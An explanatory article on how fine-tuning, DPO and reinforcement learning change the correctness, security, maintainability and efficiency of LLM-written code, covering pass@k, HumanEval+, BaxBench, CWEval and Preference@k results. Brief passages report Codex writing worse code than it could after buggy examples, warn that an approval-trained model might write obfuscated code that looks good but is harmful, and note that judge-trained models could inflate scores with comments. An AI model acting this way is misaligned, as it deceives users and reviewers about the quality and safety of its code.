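# How alignment training changes whether generated code works and how good it is in other respects

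## What is being trained, and what counts as good code?

Large language models write programs the way they write prose, by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Developers first train them on an enormous amount of text and code. They then train them again, on much less data, to give the kind of answer people want, which is called alignment training. Alignment training is meant to make a chatbot's answers helpful and harmless, while for a coding model the first aim is usually to write programs that work. Developers also want those programs to be secure, fast, readable and easy to change later, and it isn't obvious that training a model to write working programs also improves these qualities.

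The question has become more pressing because models now write working code so often. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) put the best success rates on HumanEval above 95%. If nearly every answer to a small problem works, the answers differ mostly in qualities other than whether they work.

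### A function that passes its tests

Take a website that has to remember its users' passwords. A model might offer this:

```python
import hashlib
users = {}

def register(name, password):
    users[name] = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()

def login(name, password):
    return users.get(name) == hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

A developer would probably test that the right password logs a user in, that a wrong password or an unknown username doesn't, and that the stored value differs from the password. The code passes all of these tests.

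The code is still a bad way to store passwords. MD5 is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string from which nobody can easily recover the text except by guessing. But MD5 is fast, so an attacker can try guesses quickly. MITRE's *CWE-916*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has nearly the same example and explains that someone who steals the stored hashes through another vulnerability can hash huge numbers of guesses on graphics cards and look for matches. The code also leaves out a salt, a random value hashed along with the password. Without one, two users with the same password have the same hash, and an attacker can check each guess against every account at once. MITRE shows a version with a salt but warns that MD5 is no longer secure even then. A deliberately slow function such as bcrypt, scrypt or PBKDF2 is better. A draft on password storage from the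 IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, requires servers to salt passwords and hash them with a strong function of this kind.

A version with scrypt and a random salt would pass the same four tests, so the tests can't distinguish the good program from the bad one.

The code is also harder to maintain than it needs to be, though running the program doesn't reveal this. The hashing expression appears twice, so a programmer who replaces MD5 in one function and forgets the other locks users out. The stored value doesn't record which hash function produced it, so moving old accounts to a new one is awkward.

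A fifth test could catch the missing salt by registering two users with the same password and checking that the stored values differ. The line between correctness and security therefore isn't fixed, because once somebody writes a security requirement into a test, meeting it becomes part of passing. But a test for how much computation a hash takes is more awkward to write, a test for duplicated code is more awkward still, and nobody writes tests for requirements they haven't thought of.

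### The vocabulary

Software engineers have a standard set of terms for this, ISO/IEC 25010. The current edition is ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024). It divides the quality of a software product into nine characteristics, each with several subcharacteristics. Functional correctness is a subcharacteristic of the one that the standard names functional suitability. Three of the other characteristics come up constantly in research on generated code: security, maintainability and performance efficiency. (The remaining five are compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, flexibility and safety.)

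| Term | Meaning in the standard, shortened | In the password example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The product gives its intended users accurate results | The right password works and a wrong one doesn't |
| Security | People and programs get only the access they have a right to, and the product withstands attack | Stolen hashes resist guessing |
| Maintainability | Those who look after the product can change it effectively and efficiently | Changing the hash function means editing one place |
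| Performance efficiency | The product meets its time limits and doesn't waste resources | Logging in is quick and needs little memory |

Research on code models uses functional correctness in a narrower sense. Chen and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which are small checks on a single function. They chose tests because earlier work mostly compared the text of a model's output with a reference solution, which gives low scores to the many programs that do the same job but are written differently. Passing tests is a better measure, but it's still a stand-in for the standard's idea of accurate results for real users.

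Here, a quality attribute is any property of code other than functional correctness. The standard uses "quality" more broadly, to include correctness, but an annex makes the same distinction between functional properties, which determine what software can do, and quality properties, which determine how well it does it. Programmers often talk about readability, but the standard has no separate entry for it. The closest is analysability, the part of maintainability that covers how easily someone can diagnose a fault or find the code that needs changing.

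The attributes can also conflict with each other. A slow hash is more secure but less efficient, and MITRE cautions that a carelessly configured one can open a server to denial-of-service attacks. In *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) had three models patch real software and found that, among the patches that worked, a gain in one attribute often came with a loss in another. They also reviewed a little over a hundred papers and held two workshops with practitioners. The papers were mostly about security and performance efficiency, while the practitioners cared more about maintainability and readability. Only 15 people took part in the workshops, and three of them co-wrote the study, so this is weak evidence of what industry wants.

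### How the training works

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a network over a large body of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives more probability to whatever token comes next. For Codex, OpenAI took models from its GPT family and continued this process on 159 GB of Python files from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text in front of it in the most likely way. As Chen and colleagues point out, this means it writes code as similar as possible to its training data, and GitHub holds plenty of bad code.

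Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It uses the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of chosen examples, each consisting of a prompt and one answer worth imitating. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $D$ for the set of examples. $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is its reference answer, of length $|y|$ tokens. $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the reference token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. A token to which the model gives probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training changes the model most where it gives the reference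 token a low probability. The sum covers only the answer tokens, with the prompt used as context.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex in 2021 on about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview sites and about 40,000 functions from open-source projects. To clean the set, they had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and dropped every problem on which no attempt passed the tests. The fine-tuned model solved 37.7% of HumanEval, up from 28.8%. But the loss treats every token of a reference answer as correct, so if an answer stores passwords with MD5, fine-tuning makes both MD5 and the correct login logic more likely.

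Preference optimisation needs a different sort of data: preference pairs, meaning two answers to one prompt with a mark on the better one. The most common method of this kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,g(y_w) - \beta\,g(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

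$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, and $D$ is now a set of pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of a whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and usually the output of SFT. The difference $g(y)$ therefore measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how closely the trained model stays to the reference model, with a larger $\beta$ holding it closer. At the first step $g$ is 0 for both answers, so the bracket after $\sigma$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer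 gains on the rejected one. Only the gap between the two enters the formula, which has odd consequences for the probabilities themselves.

The developer decides what "preferred" means, because the loss does not define it. Developers can build pairs from human choices, test results, or the warnings of a program that scans code for flaws. A model can learn about security from a pair in which both answers work but the preferred one hashes passwords with scrypt and the rejected one uses MD5. The pair contains no information about hashing if both answers use MD5 and one is preferred because it passes the tests.

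In reinforcement learning the examples disappear. The developer supplies prompts and a reward, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-reward answers more likely. A common form of the objective, which training maximises, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

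with $D$ now a set of prompts alone and $r(x,y)$ the reward for answer $y$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and its score is the reward. In test-reward training, the reward comes from running the generated code against tests, so human judgement enters only through the choice of tasks and tests.

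DPO and this objective are closely related. If the model could set the probability of every answer freely, the best it could do would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of probabilities: $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. A standard model of human choice puts the chance that someone prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels $Z(x)$, and what's left is the expression inside the DPO loss. That is why DPO can do without a separate reward model.

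### Why the two outcomes can part

The formula for $\pi^*$ also makes it possible to say exactly what happens to a property that the reward leaves out. Let $q(y)$ be any such property, for instance 1 if a program stores passwords securely and 0 if it doesn't. As the pressure of training, $1/\beta$, goes up, the average of $q$ for a given prompt changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[q(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\big(q(y),\,r(x,y)\big)$$

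The right-hand side is the covariance of the property and the reward across the model's own answers, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. If secure programs tend to earn more reward, training improves security even if no one aimed for it. Security gets worse if they tend to earn less, and doesn't change if security and reward are unrelated.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for the password task and 40 pass the tests. Of those 40, 10 are secure, and of the 60 that fail, 3 are secure, so 13% of all the programs are secure. If the model is then trained with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing until the failures vanish, it writes only the kinds of program that passed. Since 25% of those are secure, the share of secure programs nearly doubles. But slow hash functions take more settings, which are easy to get wrong, so secure programs may fail more often. If 30 of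 the 60 failures were secure programs that crashed, the model would start at 40% secure and the same training would lower that to 25%.

In both cases, 25% of the working programs were secure both before and after training. The share stays the same because a pass-or-fail reward multiplies the probability of every passing answer to a prompt by the same factor, so it can't favour one working program over another. Whether such training "improved security" therefore depends on whether one counts all programs or only those that work.

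Real networks can't set the probability of each answer separately, because the same parameters produce all of them. An update that fixes a bug in one program can change the style of many others. So the algebra gives a baseline, and experiments are needed to find how real networks depart from it. The same reasoning applies to SFT, where the correlation is in the data. Developers who pick examples because they pass tests also get whatever level of security those examples happen to have.

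### An old worry

In 2021 Chen and colleagues already described Codex as misaligned, meaning roughly that it could do what the user wanted but did something else. They put three solved examples before each HumanEval problem and varied whether the solutions were correct or had a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error. After buggy examples, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. They thought confusion from unusual inputs was unlikely to explain much of this, because such bugs are common on GitHub.

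Their second test is closer to the password example. They asked Codex models of different sizes for code that sets up encryption, and checked roughly 30,000 samples for settings that no expert would defend, such as RSA keys shorter than 2048 bits. A significant fraction of the samples had such settings. Larger Codex models solved steadily more of HumanEval, but the rate of insecure settings showed no robust trend over a tenfold range of sizes. This is an early case of correctness improving while a quality attribute, as far as anyone could tell, did not. However, the test covered only two kinds of setting, which is weak evidence for a claim about security in general, and they called for a larger study.

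Chen and colleagues proposed several remedies that resemble later research. Developers could remove buggy and insecure code from the pretraining data, or label the data by quality and then ask the model for high-quality code. They could fine-tune on bug-free code, which the researchers suggested obtaining by filtering existing code with formal analysis or other measures of quality, because bug-free code is so hard for people to write. Or they could use reinforcement learning from human feedback, with testing and verification tools to help the human judges. The researchers also gave a warning relevant to this last approach, that a capable enough model that learns from users' approval might write obfuscated code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful.

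## How are correctness and quality measured, and can one number hold both?

Chen and colleagues scored Codex for correctness on HumanEval and for encryption settings on a separate set of prompts. Their results show two trends across model sizes, but not how often a single program was both correct and secure. To see how training affects correctness and quality together, researchers need a measure of working code, a measure of each quality attribute and a way to combine them, and each of these can mislead.

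### Counting programs that work

The standard measure of functional correctness is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ programs written by a model passes all the tests for a problem. If a single program passes with probability $p$, then pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Nobody knows $p$, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. The obvious way is to generate $k$ programs for each problem and report the share of problems with at least one success, but this estimate is noisy. Chen and colleagues generate a larger number $n$ of programs for each problem, count the $c$ that pass, and compute

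$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ programs out of $n$, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick $k$ programs that all fail. So the fraction is the chance that $k$ programs picked at random all fail, and one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one works.

Suppose a model writes five programs and two of them work, so $n=5$ and $c=2$. For $k=1$, the formula gives $1-\frac{3}{5}=0.4$. For $k=3$, only one of the ten possible groups of three consists entirely of failures, so the result is $1-\frac{1}{10}=0.9$.

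The formula is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true pass@k. To see why, let $S$ stand for any one group of $k$ programs out of the $n$. The fraction is the share of such groups that fail completely, so its average is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{S}\Pr(\text{every program in } S \text{ fails}) = (1-p)^k$$

The sum has one term for each of the $\binom{n}{k}$ groups of $k$ programs. Every term equals $(1-p)^k$, because the model writes its programs independently and each fails with probability $1-p$. The average of the terms is therefore also $(1-p)^k$, and one minus this average is the true pass@k.

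Estimating $p$ as $c/n$ and putting that into $1-(1-p)^k$ is simpler than using the formula, but the result is too low on average. In the example, this shortcut gives 0.784 for $k=3$ instead of 0.9. You can't tell from one run which estimate is better, because $c$ varies from run to run. But suppose $p$ really is 0.4, so the true pass@3 is 0.784. Over all the values $c$ could take in five samples, the formula averages 0.784 and the shortcut only about 0.70. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut stays too low even with more than five times as many samples as $k$.

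Pass@k scores depend heavily on $k$. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, but the higher figure is useful only to someone who has the tests to identify a working program. Varied answers also help more as $k$ grows. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are) was 0.2 at $k=1$ and 0.8 at $k=100$. Training that makes a model's answers more alike could therefore raise pass@1 without raising pass@100.

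### Weak tests

Weak tests inflate pass@k because a wrong program that passes them still counts towards $c$. HumanEval has fewer than ten tests per problem on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem that asks for the common elements of two lists, in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorts the elements and then converts them to a set, a type of collection that doesn't keep its order. The function still passed because its output happened to be correct on HumanEval's short test lists.

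Researchers built HumanEval+ to catch such errors. They gave ChatGPT the reference solution to each problem, and it proposed about 30 test inputs. A separate program then made roughly a thousand more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. A generated program passes if its output matches the reference solution's on every input. For about half of the problems, they also wrote conditions that a valid input must meet, so that no program would fail on an input the problem didn't allow. Each problem has 764 tests on average.

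GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original HumanEval to 76.2% on the new tests. Other models lost different amounts, which affects comparisons between them. ChatGPT dropped from 73.2% to 63.4%, while Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, dropped only from 71.3% to 67.1% and overtook it. A training method that raises a model's original HumanEval score by three or four points may therefore not have made its code any more correct.

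Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the original benchmark's 164 reference solutions, including ten with faulty logic. One function for checking dates lacked a pair of brackets and rejected 31 December 1999.

MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks from Google, has only three tests per task. Its extended version, MBPP+, covers 378 tasks. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MBPP+ as adding an average of 104 tests per task and clarifying ambiguous wording. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) notes that MBPP+ leaves out some ill-formed problems, and shows an original MBPP test that is wrong, so a correct program fails it.

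Tests can therefore pass wrong code or reject correct code, including in benchmarks built from real software. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, in February 2026. OpenAI had audited some of the tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. For some tasks, the leading models could also reproduce the reference fix or the exact wording of the problem. By September the best score was 97%, which may partly reflect memorization. Newer benchmarks can be more accurate. An independent judge disputed the verdict in 1.4% of runs on DeepSWE, which has hand-written checks, compared with 32.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, which reused existing tests.

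Even a good test suite covers only some inputs, so code that passes may still be wrong. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) therefore calls passing code "functionally plausible" rather than "correct". Incomplete tests also affect measurements of other qualities, such as security. If a study measures security only in working programs, but a third of the programs it counts as working are wrong, its security figure includes programs that don't work.

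### Instruments for quality

Researchers have no single metric that measures overall code quality the way pass@k measures correctness. They use half a dozen measures, which give very different results for the password program that stores unsalted MD5 hashes.

| Instrument | What it measures | Result for the password program |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Matches between the source code and a list of rules | A rule against MD5 flags it |
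| Cyclomatic complexity | Number of independent paths through the code | 1 for each function, the lowest possible value |
| CPU instruction count | Work that the processor does | Very low, because MD5 is fast |
| Exploit test | Whether a particular attack succeeds | Guessing common passwords against stolen hashes succeeds |
| Model judge | A language model's opinion of the code | Depends on the judge and its instructions |
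| Human review | A programmer's opinion of the code | A reviewer who knows about password storage rejects it |

The insecure program does very well on complexity and instruction count. A study that used only these two would conclude that it's excellent code.

Static analysers examine code without running it. CodeQL and Bandit search for security flaws, while Pylint finds, among other things, code smells, which are signs of possible deeper problems. These tools take little effort to run and can cover parts of a program that no test reaches. But their rules describe how people usually write insecure code, and there are many other ways to write it. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *CWEval* with a CodeQL rule for redirects. A program that redirects users to a web address should first check that the address belongs to a trusted site, and the rule searches for certain careless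 ways of checking. It caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

Kadam collected discouraging figures from studies of the analysers' accuracy. On the same generated code, Bandit flagged between 28% and 46% of programs and CodeQL between 9.1% and 17%. CodeQL found 27 of 120 manually confirmed vulnerabilities in Java code. In a study of C and C++ code, a single analyser gave a warning on 52% of the changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities, and at least 76% of its warnings were irrelevant. Language models did much of the reading for Kadam's review, but Kadam checked each quoted number against the original paper.

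Validation results can also conflict. CyberSecEval is a security benchmark that takes vulnerable code from open-source projects and uses an analyser to score models. Its creators checked the analyser by hand and reported a precision of 96% (the share of its warnings that were right) and a recall of 79% (the share of real flaws it found). When Peng and colleagues ran the analyser on the benchmark's 1,916 vulnerable samples, it flagged only 562. They attribute this to the samples, which are incomplete snippets with syntax errors and missing dependencies. Kadam considers neither check independent, because the first comes from the benchmark's creators and the second is a rerun on extracted snippets by the creators of a rival benchmark.

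Comparing a model's code before and after training cancels out these errors only if they stay constant, and training changes how the model writes. For example, if the model switches from an insecure check that CodeQL recognises to an equally insecure one that it misses, the number of warnings falls even though the code is no safer.

Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of decision points in the code plus one. It captures one thing that makes code hard to test, but it ignores names, comments and duplication, so the hashing expression that appears twice in the password program adds nothing to its score. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions in which complexity measures added little information once the researchers accounted for size. Longer functions tend to have more branches, so a complexity score largely reflects length. A related measure, cognitive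 complexity, gives extra weight to nested branches and has somewhat better support. In an analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 code snippets, it correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how hard they found it, but not consistently with whether they understood it correctly.

Running time is the obvious measure of efficiency, but it depends on the machine and what else it is running. In one comparison that Kadam cites, running time varied by 12% from run to run, while the number of CPU instructions varied by 0.03%. But instruction counts leave out memory use and the time a processor spends waiting for data. No measure of speed helps much if the test inputs are too small. When researchers reran 1,538 tasks from four efficiency benchmarks 30 times, only 6.11% of the supposedly fast reference solutions were significantly faster than the ordinary ones.

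A model judge can assess names, comments and structure, which simple counts miss. Researchers use such judges to score benchmarks like CODAL-Bench, which covers coding preferences. The evidence that judges agree with people is weaker for quality than for correctness. On one benchmark, the correlation between judges' readability scores and human ratings was 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). An older statistical model of readability reached 0.31 for Java. In another test, every judge changed its scores when researchers made superficial edits such as renaming variables or adding comments. Judges also preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. A model trained on a judge's scores could therefore raise its own scores by writing more comments.

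Human review is the standard for checking other measures, and developers notice obstacles to production use that no benchmark captures. But human review is slow and expensive, and people are especially unreliable on security. In a user study that Kadam cites, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure.

The choice of instrument matters even more when the same one supplies the training data. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used Pylint both to choose preference pairs and to score the trained models. Such training aims to reduce Pylint warnings, and fewer warnings may or may not mean better code. Kadam's own experiments compared training techniques with the simple alternative of generating several programs and keeping the one that an analyser-based ranking put first. The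 techniques clearly beat this alternative only on issue counts from the analysers that the techniques themselves used. Kadam recommends scoring each attribute with at least one instrument that played no part in the training.

### Attacking the code

Exploit tests run a program and attack it. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests web backends this way, the parts of web applications that run on a server. It combines 28 scenarios, such as a calculator service, with 14 frameworks (toolkits for building backends) in six programming languages, for 392 tasks. The model gets an exact description of the requests the server should accept and the responses it should give. The benchmark software then starts the generated server in isolation, sends it ordinary requests to check that it works, and attacks it. Some attacks use only the server's public interface, for example to read files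 outside the permitted folder. Others inspect what the program has stored, including a dictionary attack on the passwords in its database, which could catch unsalted MD5.

Security experts wrote the attacks and refined them by studying solutions from people and from GPT-4o, partly with a static analyser. The attacks go through the server's interface, so the same ones work in every language and framework. Each scenario has attacks for 3.3 types of weakness on average.

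A successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but a program that survives may still be vulnerable to other attacks, so the share of programs that survive is an upper bound on the share that are secure. An analyser gives no such bound, because it both flags secure code and misses insecure code. The drawback of testing with attacks is that somebody has to think of each one in advance.

CWEval, by Peng and colleagues, has a similar design but uses much smaller programs. Its 119 tasks span five languages and cover 31 types of weakness. The prompts contain no hints about security, so the results reflect what a model does by default. A time limit catches programs that an attacker could slow to a halt, and a memory checker catches C programs that read or write outside their allotted memory. To validate the tests, the researchers wrote a secure solution and at least one insecure solution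 for each task. The secure one has to pass every test, and the insecure one has to pass the functional tests but fail a security test. This shows that the weakness is real and that a program can avoid it without losing functionality. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* still had to make three minor fixes to the tests before using them.

### Joint and conditional rates

A single measure can't stand in for both correctness and quality, because working programs aren't reliably well made. On one set of C# tasks that Kadam cites, the correlation between correctness and structural quality was only 0.075. Reporting a quality score for everything a model writes would also be misleading, because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, minimal complexity and a tiny instruction count. Kadam mentions a case in which deleted code got a perfect maintainability score.

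Testing correctness on one benchmark and security on another doesn't solve this. Peng and colleagues point out that the usual correctness benchmarks consist largely of algorithm puzzles, which rarely involve files, processes or sensitive data. A model could solve the puzzles, write harmless but useless code for the security tasks, and score well on both. To detect that, a study has to check the same programs for both properties. It can then calculate two ratios:

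$$\text{joint rate} = \frac{\text{working programs that meet the criterion}}{\text{all tasks}} \qquad \text{conditional rate} = \frac{\text{working programs that meet the criterion}}{\text{working programs}}$$

With one program per task, the joint rate equals the pass rate multiplied by the conditional rate.

In a hypothetical case where the measures disagree, a model writes one program for each of 100 tasks before security training and again afterward.

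| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Works, secure | 20 | 15 |
| Works, insecure | 30 | 15 |
| Doesn't work, flagged secure | 20 | 55 |
| Doesn't work, flagged insecure | 30 | 15 |
| Plain security rate | 40/100 = 40% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Conditional rate | 20/50 = 40% | 15/30 = 50% |
| Joint rate | 20/100 = 20% | 15/100 = 15% |

The plain security rate is the chance that the checker finds nothing wrong with a program from the model. It rises by 30 points here, but only because far more of the programs are broken in a harmless way, and the number that are both secure and working falls. This pattern is plausible, since one re-evaluation of methods for secure code found that many of them cut the base model's joint rate by more than half.

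The conditional rate matters to a developer who runs the tests, discards the programs that fail and wants to know how likely the rest are to be secure. That likelihood has risen from 40% to 50%. The joint rate matters to someone who hands over a task and wants working, secure code back. They now get it for 15 tasks in 100, down from 20.

Whether the training was worth it depends on what happens to the failures. A company whose programmers can write the missing code by hand might prefer the trained model, because it produces 15 insecure working programs instead of 30, and those are the ones that might reach users. Someone without programmers would probably prefer the original model.

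The joint rate, the share of programs that both work and are secure, comes closest to capturing both outcomes in one number. But a joint rate of 20% could mean that half the programs work and 40% of those are secure, or that 20% work and all of those are secure. If a study also reports the pass rate, readers can divide the joint rate by it to get the conditional rate, the share of working programs that are secure.

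The conditional rate can also mislead, because it compares different sets of tasks before and after training. Suppose that the 30 tasks with working programs after training all had working programs before, and that no program changed from insecure to secure or back. Then training broke 5 of the 20 secure programs and 15 of the 30 insecure ones. The conditional rate rose from 40% to 50% only because training broke a larger share of the insecure programs. Of the 30 tasks that the model solved both times, 15 had secure programs both before and after training.

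Something similar may have happened in a real experiment. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a test on BaxBench's 28 scenarios with one framework. The test involved no training, only security requirements added to the prompt for each task. With the requirements, the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, and the number that both worked and resisted every attack rose from 17 to 18. The conditional rate therefore rose from 65% to 86%, while the joint rate gained a single scenario, which could easily be chance. The paper calls the conditional rate descriptive because the two groups of working programs differ in size and don't match task by task.

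Yin and colleagues extended pass@k to cover quality as well. Their metric, Preference@k, uses the same formula but replaces $c$, the number of working programs, with $c_p$, the number that pass all the tests and also meet a quality criterion.

The metric's name depends on the criterion. Clean@k requires code without smells, while Efficient@k, Simple@k and Concise@k require a program that is faster, less complex or shorter than a reference solution. BaxBench and CWEval measure security in the same way. At $k=1$, each of these metrics is the joint rate.

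When $k=1$, dividing this score by pass@$k$ gives the share of working programs that are secure, but this generally fails at higher $k$. In the earlier example, two of the five programs work. If one of those two is secure, then $c_p=1$, and the formula gives 0.2 at $k=1$ and 0.6 at $k=3$. Pass@3 was 0.9, so the division at $k=3$ gives 0.67, although only half of the working programs are secure. Using a higher $k$ also means assuming that someone can recognise the secure program among the candidates, which is harder than running tests.

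Yin and colleagues report a conditional rate alongside each of these scores, and the two sometimes move in opposite directions. When they applied DPO to a fine-tuned Magicoder, an open code model, Efficient@5 fell from 21.0% to 18.4%, while the share of working programs that were efficient rose from 83.7% to 85.3%. Their security figure comes from a separate benchmark that doesn't check whether the code works, so it is neither kind of measure.

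Some of the study's conditional rates are also based on very few programs. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B, the weakest model in the study, solved only seven of the 500 test problems (1.4%) with five attempts at each. Its clean rate of 80% is therefore based on at most 35 programs, so a single program changes the rate by at least 2.8 percentage points.

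## What do fine-tuning and DPO do to correctness and to each quality attribute?

Yin and colleagues, who devised Preference@k, used it to compare SFT and DPO. They trained six open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, separately for each of six goals: correctness, security, freedom from code smells, efficiency, low complexity and conciseness. For every goal they tried SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. The results show how each method affects each attribute and, for most goals, how much it reduces correctness.

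### Making the pairs

The problems came from APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming puzzles from contest and practice sites, with human-written solutions. The half of APPS meant for training has few tests per problem, so the researchers used the other half. They kept 500 problems for testing and built training data from the remaining 4,500. For each of these, they generated ten more solutions with each of three larger models (32 to 34 billion parameters), yielding 120,833 programs that passed every test. They made a separate set of pairs for each goal.

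| Goal | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Highest-ranked program that compiles | Lowest-ranked program that compiles | 3,868 |
| Security | Program without an added vulnerability | Version with the vulnerability | 3,145 |
| Code smells | Program without smells | Program with a smell that Pylint detects | 9,077 |
| Efficiency | Fewest CPU instructions | Most CPU instructions | 3,358 |
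| Complexity | Lowest cyclomatic complexity | Highest cyclomatic complexity | 3,392 |
| Conciseness | Fewest tokens | Most tokens | 3,349 |

The correctness ranking gives programs more credit for passing hard tests. Every program and every test starts with a score of 1. Over five rounds, a program's score grows with the scores of the tests it passes, and a test's score grows with the scores of the programs that fail it. For security, the researchers had to add vulnerabilities themselves, because programming puzzles rarely contain anything for an attacker to exploit.

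In the pairs for smells, efficiency, complexity and conciseness, both programs pass all the tests, so the contrast between them has nothing to do with correctness. SFT trains the model to reproduce only the preferred program, a working solution that often comes from a person or from a model at least four times as large. SFT for low complexity therefore also trains the model to solve the puzzles. DPO uses the same preferred program but also makes the rejected program less likely, even though that program works too.

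### What the training did

Each model wrote five programs for each test problem. With five attempts, Pass@5 is just the share of the 500 problems with at least one working program, so 0.2 percentage points is one problem. The other scores ending in "@5" also require that program to meet the criterion. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the strongest of the six models, are fairly typical:

| Trained for | Measure | Original | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
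|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Pass@5 | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
| Security | Security rate | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% |
| Code smells | Clean@5 | 18.0% | 23.6% | 23.0% | 22.6% |
| | Share of working programs | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Efficiency | Efficient@5 | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| | Share of working programs | 80.8% | 84.5% | 78.0% | 85.9% |
| Complexity | Simple@5 | 6.6% | 22.8% | 18.6% | 20.4% |
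| | Share of working programs | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% |
| Conciseness | Concise@5 | 11.4% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| | Share of working programs | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

SFT raised Pass@5 for all six models, by 1.0 to 6.2 points. DPO alone raised it for five models, always by less than SFT, and lowered it slightly for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. Applying DPO after SFT didn't improve on SFT's score for any model.

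The results for smells are similar. SFT raised both Clean@5 and the share of working programs without smells for every model. DPO alone lowered both figures for three of the six models, although its training pairs differed in exactly this respect.

Complexity changed the most. In the original models, between 10% and 46% of working programs were simpler than the reference solution, and after SFT at least 96% were. With DPO alone, the share was between 35% and 69%. Efficiency changed much less, and for Qwen 7B, SFT didn't change Efficient@5 at all.

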